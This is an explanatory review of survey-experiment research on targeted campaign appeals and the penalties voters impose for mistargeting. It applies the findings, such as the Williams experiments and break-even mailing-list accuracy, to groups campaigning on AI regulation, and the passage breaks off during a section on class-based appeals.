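# Voter and audience penalties for targeted appeals and perceived inconsistency

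## Background: targeted appeals, changes of position and deliberate vagueness

Political speakers often say different things to different groups, and sometimes change what they say over time. Political scientists have tested how audiences react to both, mostly in experiments about candidates for office. People who campaign for laws on artificial intelligence face the same problem, because the arguments for a single law can be very different.

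Suppose a group wants a law that bars companies from releasing powerful AI systems until outside inspectors have tested them. Its speakers tell parents about chatbots that harm children, workers about layoffs, and nationalists about foreign control of the technology. They tell people who already worry about advanced AI that it could kill everyone. The bill is the same for every audience, and nobody has obviously lied. But a parent who comes across the extinction speech might decide that the group has one more reason to protect children, or that it mentioned children only to win parents' support. A warehouse worker who hears the speech to nationalists about China may wonder why a group that wants its country to win an AI race would slow anything down to save jobs.

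Public First Action, a US nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, is a similar case. It has ties to three political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and a third is bipartisan, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In one sentence of a press release, Chris Stewart, one of Public First Action's founders, listed children, American workers and China and said that none of them was a partisan issue. He did not include extinction in that list, but *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups spending money on AI politics, describes the network's core belief as the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading laboratories need binding rules now. That is an outsider's summary, but a voter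 could read both it and the press release.

### What the four AI arguments claim

The argument about children is that companies have released products, especially chatbots, that have already harmed young people. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that AI companies had "harmed children and ruined lives at a disturbing scale."

The jobs argument is mostly a forecast that AI will do the work people now do for pay and that the gains will go to whoever owns the machines. Aguirre made this case in the same statement, and so did the coalition behind the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which describes a race to replace people first as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs. The declaration's opening paragraph also mentions childhood, national security and democratic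 government, so its drafters chose to present nearly all the arguments to every audience together.

Some people warn that AI could end the human species, usually because systems more capable than people escape human control. This warning also reaches people nobody targeted with it. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she saw AI insiders' posts about human extinction and stopped abruptly. A campaigner who classed Kinder as a parent and sent her only a leaflet about chatbots would have misjudged what she already knew.

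"Sovereignty" is the messiest of the four because it covers at least three claims. One is national control over foreign technology, meaning that a country should not run its hospitals and ministries on systems that a company or government abroad can switch off. Another is rivalry with China, which Stewart invoked when he spoke of keeping advanced technology from adversaries. Opponents of strict regulation also cite China, but to argue for the opposite policy. Leading the Future, a political network funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, says it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority," as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports.

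The remaining sense of sovereignty is the right of US states to pass their own AI laws. Public First Action opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards, while the other side warned in an early advertisement of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." Some conservatives take the states' side. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) covers the launch of the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition for stronger AI laws and children's online safety. According to The Daily Signal, the coalition hoped to counter technology companies' efforts to eliminate state protections. However, Gage, writing after the November election, lists the Alliance among the industry's allies, so these labels need some care. A listener can easily accept one sense of sovereignty and reject another. For example, someone who wants Washington to lead a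 national effort against China may well want one federal law and no state laws.

### Four things a speaker can do

A targeted appeal is a message that promises something to one named group or speaks to that group's identity, such as a candidate telling a union hall that he will work hard for unions. A broad appeal addresses nearly everyone. In American politics, the standard broad appeal is a promise to the middle class. *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner 2011) cites a poll in which 86% of respondents placed themselves in the middle, upper-middle or lower-middle class. Mistargeting happens when a targeted appeal reaches someone outside its intended group. The outsider penalty is how much less support the speaker then gets from outsiders than a broad appeal would have earned from them.

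Campaigns can also fit a message to its reader without naming any group. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, counts a message as targeted only if its content, source or setting matches some feature of the audience, so sending one general reminder to a well-chosen list does not count. In one test he describes, Tappin and colleagues used people's demographics and moral values to choose the best of 26 messages for each person. On two policy issues, this beat sending everyone the single best message by roughly 70%. It brought no advantage in another test, which used advertisements that covered several issues. Druckman sees less risk of a backlash with this kind of targeting, since the message need not mention who the reader is. Much campaigning about AI may be of this kind. For example, a leaflet about chatbots and children can go to parents without promising to put them ahead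 of anyone else.

Repositioning, which critics call flip-flopping, means changing the policy one supports. Richard Nixon did this when he scaled back his early support for civil rights and came out against school busing. The example comes from Hillygus and Shields's book *The Persuadable Voter*, as cited in a review on Good Authority, a political science site.

Reframing means changing the reason given for a policy, as when a senator defends the same AI testing bill as child protection in the spring and as job protection in the autumn. Politicians can also reframe an issue while changing their position on it. A party that follows a shift in public opinion to avoid losing votes can look like a flip-flopper. *Changing positions without losing face* (Feddersen 2022) examines how parties use framing to make such changes with less embarrassment.

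Strategic ambiguity is deliberate imprecision. A candidate who favours "reasonable limits" on AI but will not say which limits lets listeners decide for themselves what the candidate means. Tomz and van Houweling (2009) studied this kind of vagueness, where the stated position itself is imprecise, in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*.

The group with the testing bill is reframing, because it gives different audiences different reasons for the bill, and targeting, because it chooses each reason to suit the audience. It is not repositioning, and it is not being vague, since the bill has a printed text. It would be repositioning if its speakers promised workers a ban on AI layoffs and then dropped the ban when speaking to employers. Opponents will call all of this flip-flopping, but whether ordinary listeners draw the distinction has to be tested.

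### Positions and distances

Political scientists often picture a policy question as a line. On AI regulation, for example, 0 could mean no rules and 10 a complete ban on advanced systems. Each voter has a preferred point on the line, *x*, and each speaker has a stated position, *p*. The distance between them is |*x* − *p*|, and a shorter distance means greater proximity. In the simplest theory, a voter supports the nearest speaker. Many versions square the distance, so a large gap lowers the voter's view of a speaker much more than a small one does.

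Now let a speaker move from 3 to 7. For a voter at 8 the distance shrinks from 5 to 1, and for a voter at 2 it grows from 1 to 5. If distance were all that counted, the first voter should be delighted. But she may also think less of somebody who has just changed sides, and that is a character judgement, an evaluation of the speaker's honesty, competence or decisiveness apart from agreement on policy. A rough formula for support is

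support = *a* − *b*·|*x* − *p*| + *c*·(character judgement),

where *a* is a starting level and *b* and *c* are the weights that voters give to distance and to character. A raw drop in support after a reversal mixes the two, and a good experiment on repositioning has to pull them apart.

The line also helps explain vagueness. If a speaker will say only that their position is "somewhere between 3 and 8", voters at 3 and 8 can each hope to get exactly what they want, but each could equally well fear the far end of the range.

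Pure reframing leaves *p* unchanged, so the distance to a given listener changes only if the new reason shifts that listener's own position, *x*. Any other change in support has to come through the character judgement or through guesses about what the speaker will do later. Hersh and Schaffner suggest that someone outside the group targeted by an appeal may take the promise as a clue to the speaker's other policies, or may conclude that the speaker would put the favoured group's concerns first. Similarly, a parent who hears that the "child safety" group is really worried about extinction could wonder which part of the bill the group will trade away in the final negotiations.

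### How targeting grew

Campaigns have long targeted particular groups of voters. Druckman starts with Andrew Jackson's 1828 presidential campaign, in which party workers spread through Ohio to find supporters and walk them to the polls. In 1948 Harry Truman sent observers ahead of his campaign train to find out what worried each town. In 1980 Ronald Reagan's team used private polls to match economic positions to high earners, social positions to born-again Christians, and other domestic policy positions to independents.

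These campaigns mostly had no way to keep one audience from hearing what they told another. In 1972 Nixon's stand against busing appealed to the South, but campaigns were still largely national and he had to deliver similar messages in Michigan, as Shields points out in the University of Arkansas' *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*. That changed with voter files, the lists of registered voters that states keep. Hersh and Schaffner credit a federal law, the Help America Vote Act, with pushing states to digitise them. Parties and private firms then added consumer and survey data, until a campaign could look up a household and guess what its members cared about.

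Hillygus and Shields studied how campaigns used this information in the 2004 presidential race. They collected direct mail from the last three weeks and counted about 75 issues in the material from George W. Bush's and John Kerry's sides, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Candidates emphasize hot-button issues* (2008). Wedge issues, meaning divisive questions such as stem cell research on which some voters disagree with their own party, were more prominent in the mail and almost entirely absent from mass media such as television. In Michigan, Republicans sorted voters into dozens of segments with names like "tax and terrorism moderates" and told different segments that different issues were Bush's top priority. Bush did not have to change his positions to do this, because only the stated priority varied between households.

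The pattern is good evidence that campaign professionals expected an outsider penalty, since they put divisive material where outsiders were unlikely to see it. It is much weaker evidence that the method won votes. Hillygus and Shields estimated that 2.8 million people voted for the other party's candidate in the battleground states, where Bush's margin was about 200,000. According to the Good Authority review, Hillygus and Shields did not split those defectors by party, so the net gain to either candidate is unknown, and 89% of Democrats and 93% of Republicans voted for their own party's candidate that year.

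Tools for targeting voters have kept improving. By 2024 a firm run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, was offering AI that could help write customised emails and find persuadable voters (Fortune, 2024).

### Why researchers use invented candidates

Researchers cannot measure the effect of a targeted message just by checking whether its recipients later supported the sender, because campaigns choose their audiences. Hersh and Schaffner quote a handbook by the consultant Hal Malchow in which the first step is to decide which audience is most receptive to the message. If a group mails its chatbot leaflet to parents who were already angry about chatbots, and 70% of them later back the bill, the leaflet may have had no effect. Campaigns also do not publish their mail, researchers who get hold of it usually cannot tell who received it, and people remember campaign contact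 badly. The effect of vagueness is similarly hard to measure, since a politician may be vague because a clear answer would be unpopular.

A survey experiment avoids the problem of chosen audiences by randomly assigning each respondent one of two or more versions of a text, then asking everyone the same questions. Hersh and Schaffner, for instance, invented a congressional candidate called Williams and varied the group he promised to work for. Narrow promises generally gained him little support inside the group and lost him support outside it.

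The treatment effect for one person is the difference between the answer she would give after reading one text and the answer she would give after reading the other. Nobody can observe it, because she reads only one. But random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike on average, so the difference between their average answers estimates the average treatment effect. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can interpret this difference as an effect of the text plus random noise. For example, if outsiders rate a candidate at 48 out of 100 on average after a broad appeal and at 41 after a targeted one, the estimated effect is −7 points, which is an outsider penalty of 7.

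The amount of noise depends on how many people read each text. Ratings of Williams varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points. With 200 readers per text, chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 6.5 points in 19 surveys out of 20. With 15 readers per text, the figure is about 24 points. An experiment can therefore measure the general public's reaction fairly well but a small group's reaction very poorly, which is a problem when the candidate was courting that group.

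Survey experiments also differ from campaigns because respondents are shown the message, while real voters may never see it, or may see it along with an opponent's reply. EGAP cites work by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo in which information about corruption had very different effects on support for incumbents in a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same setting. Another problem is pretreatment. If people have already met an argument outside the survey, those who aren't shown it in the survey have still absorbed it, and the measured effect shrinks. This is a concern for AI messages in late 2026, because respondents who have seen extinction warnings all autumn have already been exposed to the argument, whichever text they are assigned.

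## A candidate who promises to work for one group

Hersh and Schaffner ran their first experiment with the fictional candidate Williams in October 2010, shortly before the congressional elections. It was part of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), an academic survey that the polling firm YouGov/Polimetrix ran online. The firm drew a random target sample of American adults, then looked in its volunteer panel for people who matched them on age, race, education, party, church attendance and several other traits. The 2,500 participants read a short description of Williams and answered one question about him.

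Each respondent read one of eight versions of the description, chosen at random. About half read that Williams was a Democrat and the rest that he was a Republican. He vowed to "work hard on behalf of" either the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to vote for him if they lived in his district, from 0 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely).

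Hersh and Schaffner wanted groups that either party could believably court. They chose Latinos over African Americans, for example, because Republicans had mostly conceded the Black vote, while both parties were still competing for Latinos. They used the middle-class promise as the broad appeal and compared every other promise with it.

### How people rated Williams

Williams got his highest ratings when he promised to work for the middle class, averaging near the midpoint of the scale whichever party he belonged to. With most of the narrow promises, his average fell to about 30. His party made a clear difference only when he promised to work for religious conservatives. With that promise, he averaged 40.5 as a Republican and 23.4 as a Democrat.

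Respondents' party loyalties affected all of these ratings. Across the four promises, strong Democrats gave a Democratic Williams 56 on average, and strong Republicans gave him 13. After a middle-class promise, the ratings therefore formed two rough clusters, with high ratings from people who shared his party and low ratings from people who didn't. After a narrow promise, the high cluster mostly disappeared and ratings concentrated near the bottom of the scale. This suggests that Williams was losing people who would normally back their party's candidate, as well as displeasing people who would never have voted for him.

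An average over all respondents can't show how the targeted group reacted. Born-again Christians, who stood in for religious conservatives, made up 32% of the sample, while Hispanics and current union members made up about 7% each. To separate members' reactions from outsiders', Hersh and Schaffner fitted a regression, here a formula that predicts a rating from the respondent's party and group memberships, Williams's party, and the promise.

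A single sentence saying that an unknown Republican would work for religious conservatives had large effects on his rating. Among people who were not born-again, this promise lowered his rating by 29.77 points compared with a promise to work for the middle class. Born-again Christians reacted 52.35 points more favourably, so their rating of him rose by 22.58 points (52.35 − 29.77). For political independents, the formula gives a rise from about 47 to about 70 among born-again Christians and a fall from about 52 to 22 among everyone else.

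No other narrow promise reliably raised support in the group it named. In the regression, a Republican who courted Latinos gained 17.5 points among Hispanics, but so few Hispanics took part that Hersh and Schaffner could not rule out chance. A Democrat who courted Latinos gained nothing among Hispanics. A Democrat who made a promise to unions gained 6.4 points among union members, which could also be due to chance, while a Republican who made the same promise lost 13.4 points among them.

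Hersh and Schaffner had expected the Democrat's promises to Latinos and unions to have more effect, because people had good reason to believe them. They suggest that union members and Latinos may already assume that a Democrat works for them, so they learn nothing new from the promise. Group identity may also be weak, so that a Latino voter doesn't particularly feel that a promise to Latinos is about her. A Democrat's vow to religious conservatives may strike born-again voters as empty, because an insincere candidate could make it just as easily. Born-again voters think that some Republicans share their agenda and others do not, so the promise helps them judge which kind of Republican Williams is.

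Campaigns may aim such promises at activists rather than ordinary voters, so Hersh and Schaffner reran the analysis on the roughly one-third of their sample who had attended a local political meeting, put up a sign, worked for a campaign or given money. The Republican's gain among born-again Christians grew to nearly 40 points, but the other promises still brought no significant gain.

Hersh and Schaffner also looked at independents and people who only lean towards a party, since they might be easier to persuade. In this group, the Republican who courted Latinos lost about 47 points among Hispanics, compared with a gain of 17.5 points among Hispanics in the full sample. Hersh and Schaffner treat the loss as statistically reliable, but it is hard to trust because the analysis covered only 648 people. If 7% of them were Hispanic, about six Hispanics read each version of the text. The large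 swing between two overlapping samples looks like the effect of a handful of respondents.

### What the 2013 article added

The experiment with eight versions comes from a conference paper that Hersh and Schaffner presented in Chicago in 2011. Their journal article, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), drew on multiple survey experiments. "Ambiguity" in the title refers to appeals that name no particular group, while the research on vague candidates in a later section concerns imprecise policy positions.

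Williams returned with a reworded promise, and according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, the groups were now union households, gun owners, born-again Christians and Latinos. In the version the magazine quotes, Williams "pledges to represent the interests of Latinos in Congress," while the broad version still had him working hard on behalf of the middle class. The two versions differ in the verb as well as the group, so the comparison is slightly less clean than in 2011, when only the group changed.

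Latinos rated Williams about the same after either message, but non-Latinos rated him about 25 points lower after the Latino message. In the 2011 data, the equivalent losses were 22.2 points for a Republican and 19.1 for a Democrat, so the penalty from people outside the group also appeared with different wording.

The overall conclusion also became harsher on targeting. The 2011 paper ended with a prominent exception for Republicans and religious conservatives. In the 2013 abstract, Hersh and Schaffner write that voters "rarely" prefer targeted pandering to general messages, which still allows for some exceptions, and that people outside the group penalise candidates enough to erase the gains from targeting.

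### How accurate a mailing list has to be

Whether the outsider penalty erases the gains depends on how many outsiders get the message. A candidate writing to born-again Christians would avoid the penalty if his list contained no one else, but such lists include some people by mistake.

Suppose a share *p* of the people on the list really belong to the group. Each member who reads the targeted appeal raises her rating by *g* points compared with the broad appeal, and each outsider lowers his by *c* points. The average change per letter is then

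*p*·*g* − (1 − *p*)·*c*.

The campaign breaks even when this equals zero, which happens at

*p* = *c* / (*g* + *c*).

The targeted letter beats the broad one only if the list is more accurate than this; otherwise, the campaign should send everyone the promise about the middle class. If the targeted letter does not increase support among group members, or reduces it, the broad letter is the better choice however accurate the list is.

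The break-even rates in the table come from applying this rule to the regression coefficients that Hersh and Schaffner report in the 2011 paper.

| Promise to | Williams's party | Change among members | Change among outsiders | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious conservatives | Republican | +22.6 | −29.8 | 57% |
| Religious conservatives | Democrat | −9.7 | −35.9 | none |
| Latinos | Republican | +17.5 | −22.2 | 56% |
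| Latinos | Democrat | 0.0 | −19.1 | about 100% |
| Unions | Republican | −13.4 | −21.6 | none |
| Unions | Democrat | +6.4 | −18.3 | 74% |

For instance, suppose the Republican mails his religious promise to 1,000 people. If 750 of them are born-again, he gains 22.6 points with each of them and loses 29.8 with each of the other 250, for an average gain of 9.5 points per letter. If only 500 are born-again, he loses an average of 3.6 points per letter.

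The same rule applies to television, which reaches the whole public. Born-again Christians were 32% of the sample, far below the 57% that the Republican needs, so he should do worse with the religious promise than with the middle-class one. He did, averaging 40.5 against roughly 50. In a district where two-thirds of voters were born-again, he could do better with the religious promise even on television.

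These percentages are less precise than they look. The estimates of losses among outsiders are fairly reliable, since most respondents are outsiders to any given group. Their standard errors, which measure how far chance is likely to have moved an estimate, are about 4 or 5 points in the Republican rows. There are also enough born-again Christians to give a usable estimate of the gain among them. If we treat members and outsiders as separate samples, the standard errors imply a range of about 48% to 66% for the break-even rate of the Republican's religious promise.

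The 74% figure for a Democrat who courts unions is much less certain. The main regression used 1,791 answers, so only around 16 union members read each version. The measured gain of 6.4 points among union members is consistent with a true gain of zero or of 20 points. The list would have to be 100% accurate if the true gain is zero, but only 48% accurate if it is 20 points. The 56% figure for a Republican who courts Latinos has the same weakness.

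The 2013 results are less favorable for appeals to Latinos. If members gain roughly nothing and outsiders lose 25 points, close to 100% of recipients must be Latino for the message to break even. Eitan Hersh estimated that 25% of the people whom campaigns target as Latino do not identify that way, Yale Alumni Magazine reports. With that error rate, Williams would lose about 6 points per recipient on average, and he would need to gain more than 8 points among actual Latinos to break even. Hersh, who is married and Jewish, also looked himself up in a database that campaigns use and found that it listed him as an unmarried Protestant.

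The break-even rule depends on the share of people on a list who belong to the group. Many published accuracy figures instead give the share of the group that a file correctly identifies, which can be very different. Pew Research Center's *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, for example, compared what data vendors recorded about people with what those people said about themselves. The vendors correctly classified 64% to 75% of the people who called themselves Hispanic, and four files that Pew compared on religion correctly classified 62% to 77% of Protestants.

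Suppose a file finds 70% of Hispanic voters and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as Hispanic. In a district of 10,000 voters where 1,000 are Hispanic, the list will contain 700 Hispanic voters and 450 others, so 61% of the people on it will be Hispanic. If 4,000 of the voters are Hispanic, the list will contain 2,800 Hispanic voters and 300 others, so 90% will be Hispanic. Mailing small, scattered groups is therefore riskier than mailing large ones, even if the data are equally good.

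Some traits are much harder to predict than ethnicity or religion. In the files that estimated household income, only 30% to 46% of people were in the correct one of four brackets. One file had no estimate of education for 57% of the people it covered. An AI group writing to parents would want to know the number of children in a household, which some vendors supply, but Pew Research Center checked only education, income and religion among the commercial data.

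Campaigns also guess what people think about particular policies. Endres (2016), in *The Accuracy of Microtargeted Policy Positions*, compared such guesses from the 2012 election with survey answers and found that they were right 36% to 82% of the time, depending on the issue and the state. The guesses were most accurate in Florida, where voters give their party, and the state asks for their race, when they register. This is only a loose comparison, because guessing opinions isn't the same as guessing group membership, but a campaign with 36% accuracy would fall well short of every break-even rate in the table, and one with 82% would exceed the 74%.

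The rule probably overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that the outsiders on a list are typical outsiders, and they usually won't be. Where states do not record ethnicity, vendors infer it from clues such as surnames and neighbourhoods. A woman whom the file wrongly marks as Latino may well have a Latino husband or live on a mostly Latino street, and she might not mind the letter.

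It also understates the danger because a recipient can post a letter online, or an opponent can read it out in a debate. Suppose that each letter reaches *k* extra outsiders in this way. The letter is then worth sending only if *p*·*g* is at least (1 − *p* + *k*)·*c*. Even with a perfect mailing list, the Republican's religious promise is no longer worth making once *k* exceeds 22.6/29.8, or about 0.76. If more than three outsiders hear about the promise for every four letters sent to born-again Christians, he would have done better to promise to work for the middle class. For a group that sends one message to parents and another to nationalists, a single news story comparing the two could matter more than any error in the mailing list.

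### Why outsiders lower their ratings

Hersh and Schaffner suggest that voters outside the group may take a candidate's promise as a clue to his policies or his priorities. A voter who hears that Williams will work for unions may guess that he favours laws that make strikes easier. If she opposes such laws, his views will seem further from hers than they did before.

Voters may also worry about a candidate's priorities, because a member of Congress has limited time and can win only so many fights. A self-employed plumber who supports every law that unions want might see no distance between himself and Williams on policy, yet still worry that Williams will answer the unions' calls before his.

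The two explanations make different predictions. If the promise works only as a policy clue, people who like the group's agenda should not punish Williams for courting it, and might even reward him. A voter who already knows all his positions should not react either, because she learns nothing new from the promise. If voters care about his priorities, both kinds of voter might still penalize him. A clean test would list Williams's positions in full, vary only the group he promises to serve, and measure how much of the penalty remains. Hersh and Schaffner did not run that test, and their one-line descriptions left respondents to guess almost everything.

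Their data slightly favour the explanation about priorities over the one about policy clues. Most Americans probably assume that a Democrat is friendly to unions, so the union promise should tell them little about a Democrat's policies and more about a Republican's. If outsiders were reacting to the policy clue, they should therefore react much less when the Democrat makes the promise. But he lost 18.3 points among them and the Republican lost 21.6, a difference well within chance. An 18-point drop is also large for a promise that people could have guessed from his party label.

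However, a voter might still treat the promise as a clue about policy, reasoning that most Democrats talk about the middle class and that one who names unions instead must be unusually far to the left. Some respondents may also simply dislike unions or religious conservatives and resent anyone who supports them, without inferring anything about what Williams would do in office. A single rating from 0 to 100 cannot distinguish between these reactions.

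For an AI campaign, it matters which explanation is right. Publishing the text of its bill can correct outsiders who are mostly guessing at its policy, but does much less to reassure people who expect the campaign to trade part of the bill away.

### Weaknesses of the experiment, and evidence from real campaigns

The experiment has no version in which Williams promises nothing, so it doesn't show how much of the 20-point gap is a penalty for the narrow promise. His rating of about 50 after the middle-class promise may be inflated, because many Americans think of themselves as middle class. If he would have scored 40 with no promise, only about half of the gap is a penalty, and the rest is a reward for the more popular promise. The comparison still suits a candidate choosing between the two messages, but it is less helpful to a campaigner who wants to know whether a narrow message is better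 than none.

About a third of respondents chose "not sure" instead of rating Williams, and Hersh and Schaffner discarded their answers. People were equally likely to say "not sure" in all eight versions, so comparisons between the promises are probably still fair. But the results describe people who were willing to rate an unfamiliar candidate based on two sentences, and more cautious voters may react less.

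Respondents also knew almost nothing else about the candidate. Hersh and Schaffner point out that people tend to react strongly to new facts when they know little, which makes the weak response inside the targeted groups more surprising. The same tendency gives us reason to doubt the strong response outside them. A real voter might know that her congressman got a bridge repaired and voted against a tax rise. If she then learns that he promised to help Latinos, it's hard to imagine her opinion of him dropping by 25 points on a 100-point scale.

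On the other hand, the promise was a single vague sentence, while a campaign that is serious about union votes sends several letters that mention actual policies. Hersh and Schaffner accept that the weak promise may have muted the effect on group members. They also note that they measured persuasion, not turnout. Many political scientists think that campaigns use targeted messages mainly to get existing supporters to vote. If the union promise changed no minds but got more union members to vote, the Democrat would have gained a benefit that the 0-to-100 question doesn't measure, and the true break-even rate would be lower than 74%.

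Lower ratings also do not always mean lost votes. When a committed Republican's rating of a Democratic Williams falls from 15 to 5, Williams loses no votes, but the break-even rule counts a 10-point loss. The disappearance of the high ratings suggests that much of the damage was more serious than this, but it is unclear how many votes he would lose.

Endres (2020), in *Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior*, used official records of the people whom Mitt Romney's presidential campaign contacted in 2012. Democrats who received a message about an issue on which they agreed with Romney were less likely to support Barack Obama and more likely to abstain or back Romney. Other Democrats received a message about an issue on which they disagreed with him, a kind of mistargeting that had minimal effects on how they voted.

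That is far from a 25-point penalty. Part of the difference must be that Democrats already knew plenty about Romney before his campaign contacted them, and few supported him to begin with. The messages were also about issues, so they did not say that Romney would put another group first. The campaign chose whom to contact, so the records show only associations. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that a leaflet reaching the wrong voter does nearly as much damage as the Williams experiments found.

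The penalty may be larger when a message contains an argument that the reader rejects. *Costly Values* (Peterson and Simonovits, 2017) tested evidence-based and value-based justifications for a politician's position on taxes. Each justification changed support only slightly among its intended audience and could reduce support among other people who saw it. This can happen without any group of voters feeling left out. As Druckman describes the results, adding a justification based on fairness did little for the candidate's support among people who shared his position and lowered it among people who did not.

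Mistargeting can also help a candidate. In *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, Kang (2024) showed 1,137 American adults messages from a fictional Senate candidate, based on a real campaign's emails and television advertisements. Participants' views of him depended on which messages they saw, and some messages meant for other voters raised his standing while others lowered it. The policy-clue explanation can account for this, since a reader may like what she learns from an email meant for someone else. The result is harder to explain if outsiders always resent attention to another group, though realistic campaign material contains a lot besides promises to groups. Later experiments with appeals to women and workers as well as Latinos give a better idea of when outsiders mind.

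## Appeals to Latino, female and working-class voters, as seen by everyone else

Williams lost between 18 and 36 points among people outside a group when he promised to work for that group instead of the middle class. Later studies that tried other groups, wording and countries found a much less consistent penalty. White Democrats turned against presidential candidates who courted Latinos, but well-off Danes and Americans hardly minded a candidate who put the working class ahead of them.

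### Appeals to Latinos

Mara Cecilia Ostfeld, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran three experiments on white voters for *The New White Flight?* (2019). In June 2012, 578 white adults watched one of two 30-second advertisements for Barack Obama. Both had the same pictures and message, but one was entirely in English and the other was partly in Spanish, with English subtitles. White Democrats rated Obama about 11 percentage points lower after the version with Spanish, according to *White Democrats less likely to support presidential candidates who court Latino voters*, from The Journalist's Resource. White Republicans gave him low ratings after both versions.

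In October 2016, Ostfeld showed white adults a mock news homepage with the headline "Hillary Courts Latino Voters" or "Hillary Courts Undecided Voters." Among 343 participants, white Democrats who read the Latino headline were almost 10 points less likely to say they would vote for Hillary Clinton. Ostfeld repeated the test with 269 people on October 31, and white Democrats who read the Latino headline were about 9 points less likely to choose Clinton and 11 points more likely to choose Donald Trump. Both headlines contained the word "courts", so a general distaste for electioneering can't explain the difference. Support for Clinton fell even though participants saw only a news report that she was seeking Latino votes, not a message meant for Latinos.

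But these samples are small. If half of the 269 participants were Democrats and 80% of those backed Clinton, chance could produce a gap of about 13 points between the headlines. Across all the white participants in that test, people who read the Latino headline were more than twice as likely to pick Trump, and it's hard to believe that one headline had that much effect eight days before a presidential election. All three experiments found effects in the same direction, so the penalty was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

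In *Do Bilinguals Respond More Favorably to Candidate Advertisements*, Flores and Coppock (2018) used nearly identical advertisements that three politicians had recorded in English and Spanish. Bilingual Latinos who saw the Spanish version were 4.9 points more likely to support Jeb Bush, and the gain was the same for Filemon Vela, a Latino Democrat running for Congress in Texas. Mike Coffman, a white Republican congressman from Colorado, gained nothing. They also showed the Vela and Coffman advertisements to about 1,340 people who spoke only English. In this group, the Spanish version lowered support for Coffman by 18.7 points. Support for Vela was 2 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

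After the English advertisements, 51.3% of English speakers supported Coffman, a white Republican, and 36.6% supported Vela, a Latino Democrat. After the Spanish ones, the figures were almost level, at 32.6% and 34.6%. In his English script, Coffman said he didn't care much for Trump, didn't trust Clinton and would stand up to whichever of them won, a message with wide appeal in October 2016. Vela's script was about how his parents had taught him to be honest and work hard. Much of Coffman's loss may have come from viewers who knew no Spanish missing his popular message, so the results don't necessarily show that English speakers punish a white Republican for using Spanish but forgive a Latino Democrat.

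English speakers also became about 15 points less likely to say that either man cared about people like them. They may have felt left out, but they also could not understand the promise to serve voters in both scripts, which could also explain the drop. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally badly to Coffman's Spanish.

Flores and Coppock simulated a campaign whose Spanish advertisement gains 5 points among bilinguals and loses 15 among English speakers who see it. On those figures, if a fifth of a district is bilingual, the advertisement loses more support than it gains once it reaches about 8% of the English speakers.

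Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta (2023), in *Se Habla Español*, also expected a backlash from Anglos, their term for white English speakers, but did not find one. Participants heard a speech by a fictional state legislator named either Josh Martin or Josué Martínez. The speech was either all in English or had two sentences in Spanish, spoken with a native or an American accent. One actor recorded every version. Participants said how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and whether they liked him, trusted him and would feel represented by him.

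In October 2020, 506 Anglo participants rated the candidate 6.6 points higher out of 100 when he spoke native-sounding Spanish than when he spoke only English. That sample leaned Democratic, so Zárate and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later with 1,000 Anglos whose party loyalties matched the 2020 presidential vote. The candidate's language made no reliable difference to their ratings. About 330 people heard each version, so the experiment would very likely have detected a 20-point penalty.

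Native-sounding Spanish raised candidates' ratings among Hispanic participants by 12 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Spanish with an American accent did not reliably raise ratings, and it lowered the Hispanic candidate's ratings compared with speaking only English. A clumsy appeal can therefore fail with its intended audience even if outsiders don't mind it.

These results are difficult to reconcile with Ostfeld's. In Ostfeld's work, White Democrats rated Obama lower for an advertisement partly in Spanish, with subtitles, while the Anglo Democrats and liberals in *Se Habla Español* tended to rate Spanish speakers more highly. One possible reason is that Zárate and colleagues told participants that the legislator's district was 70.8% Latino. Speaking some Spanish there is ordinary courtesy, and the rest of the speech promised better schools and infrastructure for everyone.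 Obama and Clinton were seeking votes from the whole country. White Democrats may also have changed their minds between 2016 and 2020. None of these experiments tested such differences separately, so the conflict remains unresolved. A researcher on race and voting reported finding a way to galvanise Latinos that also energises white voters, but did so in a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *There are right — and wrong — ways to court voters of color* (2020), which is weak evidence.

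### Appeals to women and workers

Appeals to women have done better among voters they don't target. In *Political candidates can successfully use targeted appeals to increase support* (Holman, Schneider and Pondel, 2015), half of the respondents saw a candidate's website about violence against women and the other half saw one about transportation. Women who saw the page about violence were more likely to vote for the candidate, whether the candidate was a man or a woman. Men also became more favourable to the female candidate but did not react to the male one.

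Men had little reason to object, since most presumably want less violence against women and the website did not imply that the candidate would neglect anything they cared about. The two websites differed in subject as well as audience, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the issue from the effect of addressing women. Holman and colleagues limit their conclusion to appeals that say something substantive about the candidate's positions, and leave open whether an empty declaration of support for women would work as well.

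In *Does Class-Based Campaigning Work?*, Robison, Stubager and colleagues used a far more confrontational message. Their fictional candidate complained that "too much attention" had gone to the upper middle class and said that politicians should prioritise working-class people such as construction workers and cleaners, but he promised no policy. Respondents in the comparison group learned only his name, party and the office he was running for. The researchers surveyed 2,025 Danes in 2017 and 1,884 Americans in 2018, and randomly assigned the candidate to the main left-wing or right-wing party.

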